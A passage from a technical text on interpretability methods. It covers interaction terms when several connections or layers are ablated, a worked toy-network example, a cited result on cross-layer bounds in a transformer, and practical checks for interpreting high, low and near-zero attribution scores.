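Interactions can be larger when a signal passes through both removed connections. In the small network, removing x→a1 changes y by −0.5, and removing b2→y changes it by +1.5. These effects sum to +1.0, but removing both connections changes y by −0.5, so the interaction is −1.5. Without the signal from a1, b2 is already off, so removing its connection to y has no further effect.

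Gates like those in SNIP give a formula for this term. Let c multiply x→a1 and d multiply b2→y, with both gates at 1 in the intact network. The output is then:

y = 1 + 2c − 0.5·d·ReLU(4c − 1)

The interaction, which first-order scores do not include, is the integral of the mixed second derivative ∂²y/∂c∂d over both gates from 0 to 1. This derivative measures how the effect of one gate changes as the other moves. It is −2 when c is above 0.25 and 0 when c is below, so the integral is −2·0.75 = −1.5.

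*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) derives the corresponding result for weights ablated in several layers of a transformer. It starts from a simplified model in which ablating one component does not change the contributions of the others. The real network's output differs from this model's prediction by one term for each ablated layer, plus a remainder. A layer's term is zero if the MLP is the only part of that layer ablated. The remainder is the joint effect of ablating the layers minus the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. For two layers, it is a double integral like the one above.

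Limiting the size of the remainder requires knowing how strongly later layers can respond to a change in an earlier one. Attention makes this difficult because its response has no limit that holds for all inputs. Khemais therefore derives a limit on how much one head's output can respond to a small change in a single key or value token, given the actual activations. At 12 places in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the measured response never exceeded this limit.

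That result supports the derivation but doesn't give a useful limit on interactions between distant layers. Getting one would require combining the limits for all the layers in between. Khemais hasn't tested this and expects the combined limit to be loose.

Khemais also used activation patching to find the components that the same model relies on for five John and Mary prompts. Ablating components together produced a measurable interaction on three of the five. This is evidence that interactions between layers occur in a pretrained model, but five prompts are too few to estimate how common they are.

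Khemais cites concurrent work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who prove that the effect of patching a component includes an interaction with the state of the other components. This interaction grows with the distance between the original and patched activations, and is negligible where the model is close to linear. Adding up the scores of separate components should therefore be more accurate when the patched activations are closer to the originals.

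### Interpreting a score

A high score is a good reason to test a component, but patching it may have a much smaller effect than predicted if the slope changes between the original and patched activations or if later layers compensate. Patching the top 100 components one at a time takes only 100 forward passes per prompt pair. If the claim is about a group of components, one should also patch them all together.

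A low score usually means that a component has little effect alone, but many small effects can add up. If 10,000 connections each contribute 0.001, they contribute 10 in total. Replacing all the low-scoring components together measures their combined effect in one run. Patching a random sample of them one at a time can reveal components with large effects that the scores missed. If none of 300 sampled components has a large effect, then with about 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the low-scoring components do.

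A score near zero can have several causes, which call for different checks:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The signal is the same on both prompts | Use another contrast prompt or baseline |
| Saturation | Integrate the gradient or patch the component |
| Cancelling paths | Compute the gross contribution, or remove the outgoing connections one at a time |
| A backup component | Remove the component together with the suspected backup |
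| No influence on the output | The score stays near zero in all these checks |

A backup component is the hardest to detect, because patching or ablating it alone also has an effect near zero. For pruning, it may be enough to delete the low-scoring parts and measure the accuracy of the remaining network. To support a claim that a particular component plays no role, it is also necessary to remove it together with other components, on more than one prompt and with more than one replacement value.
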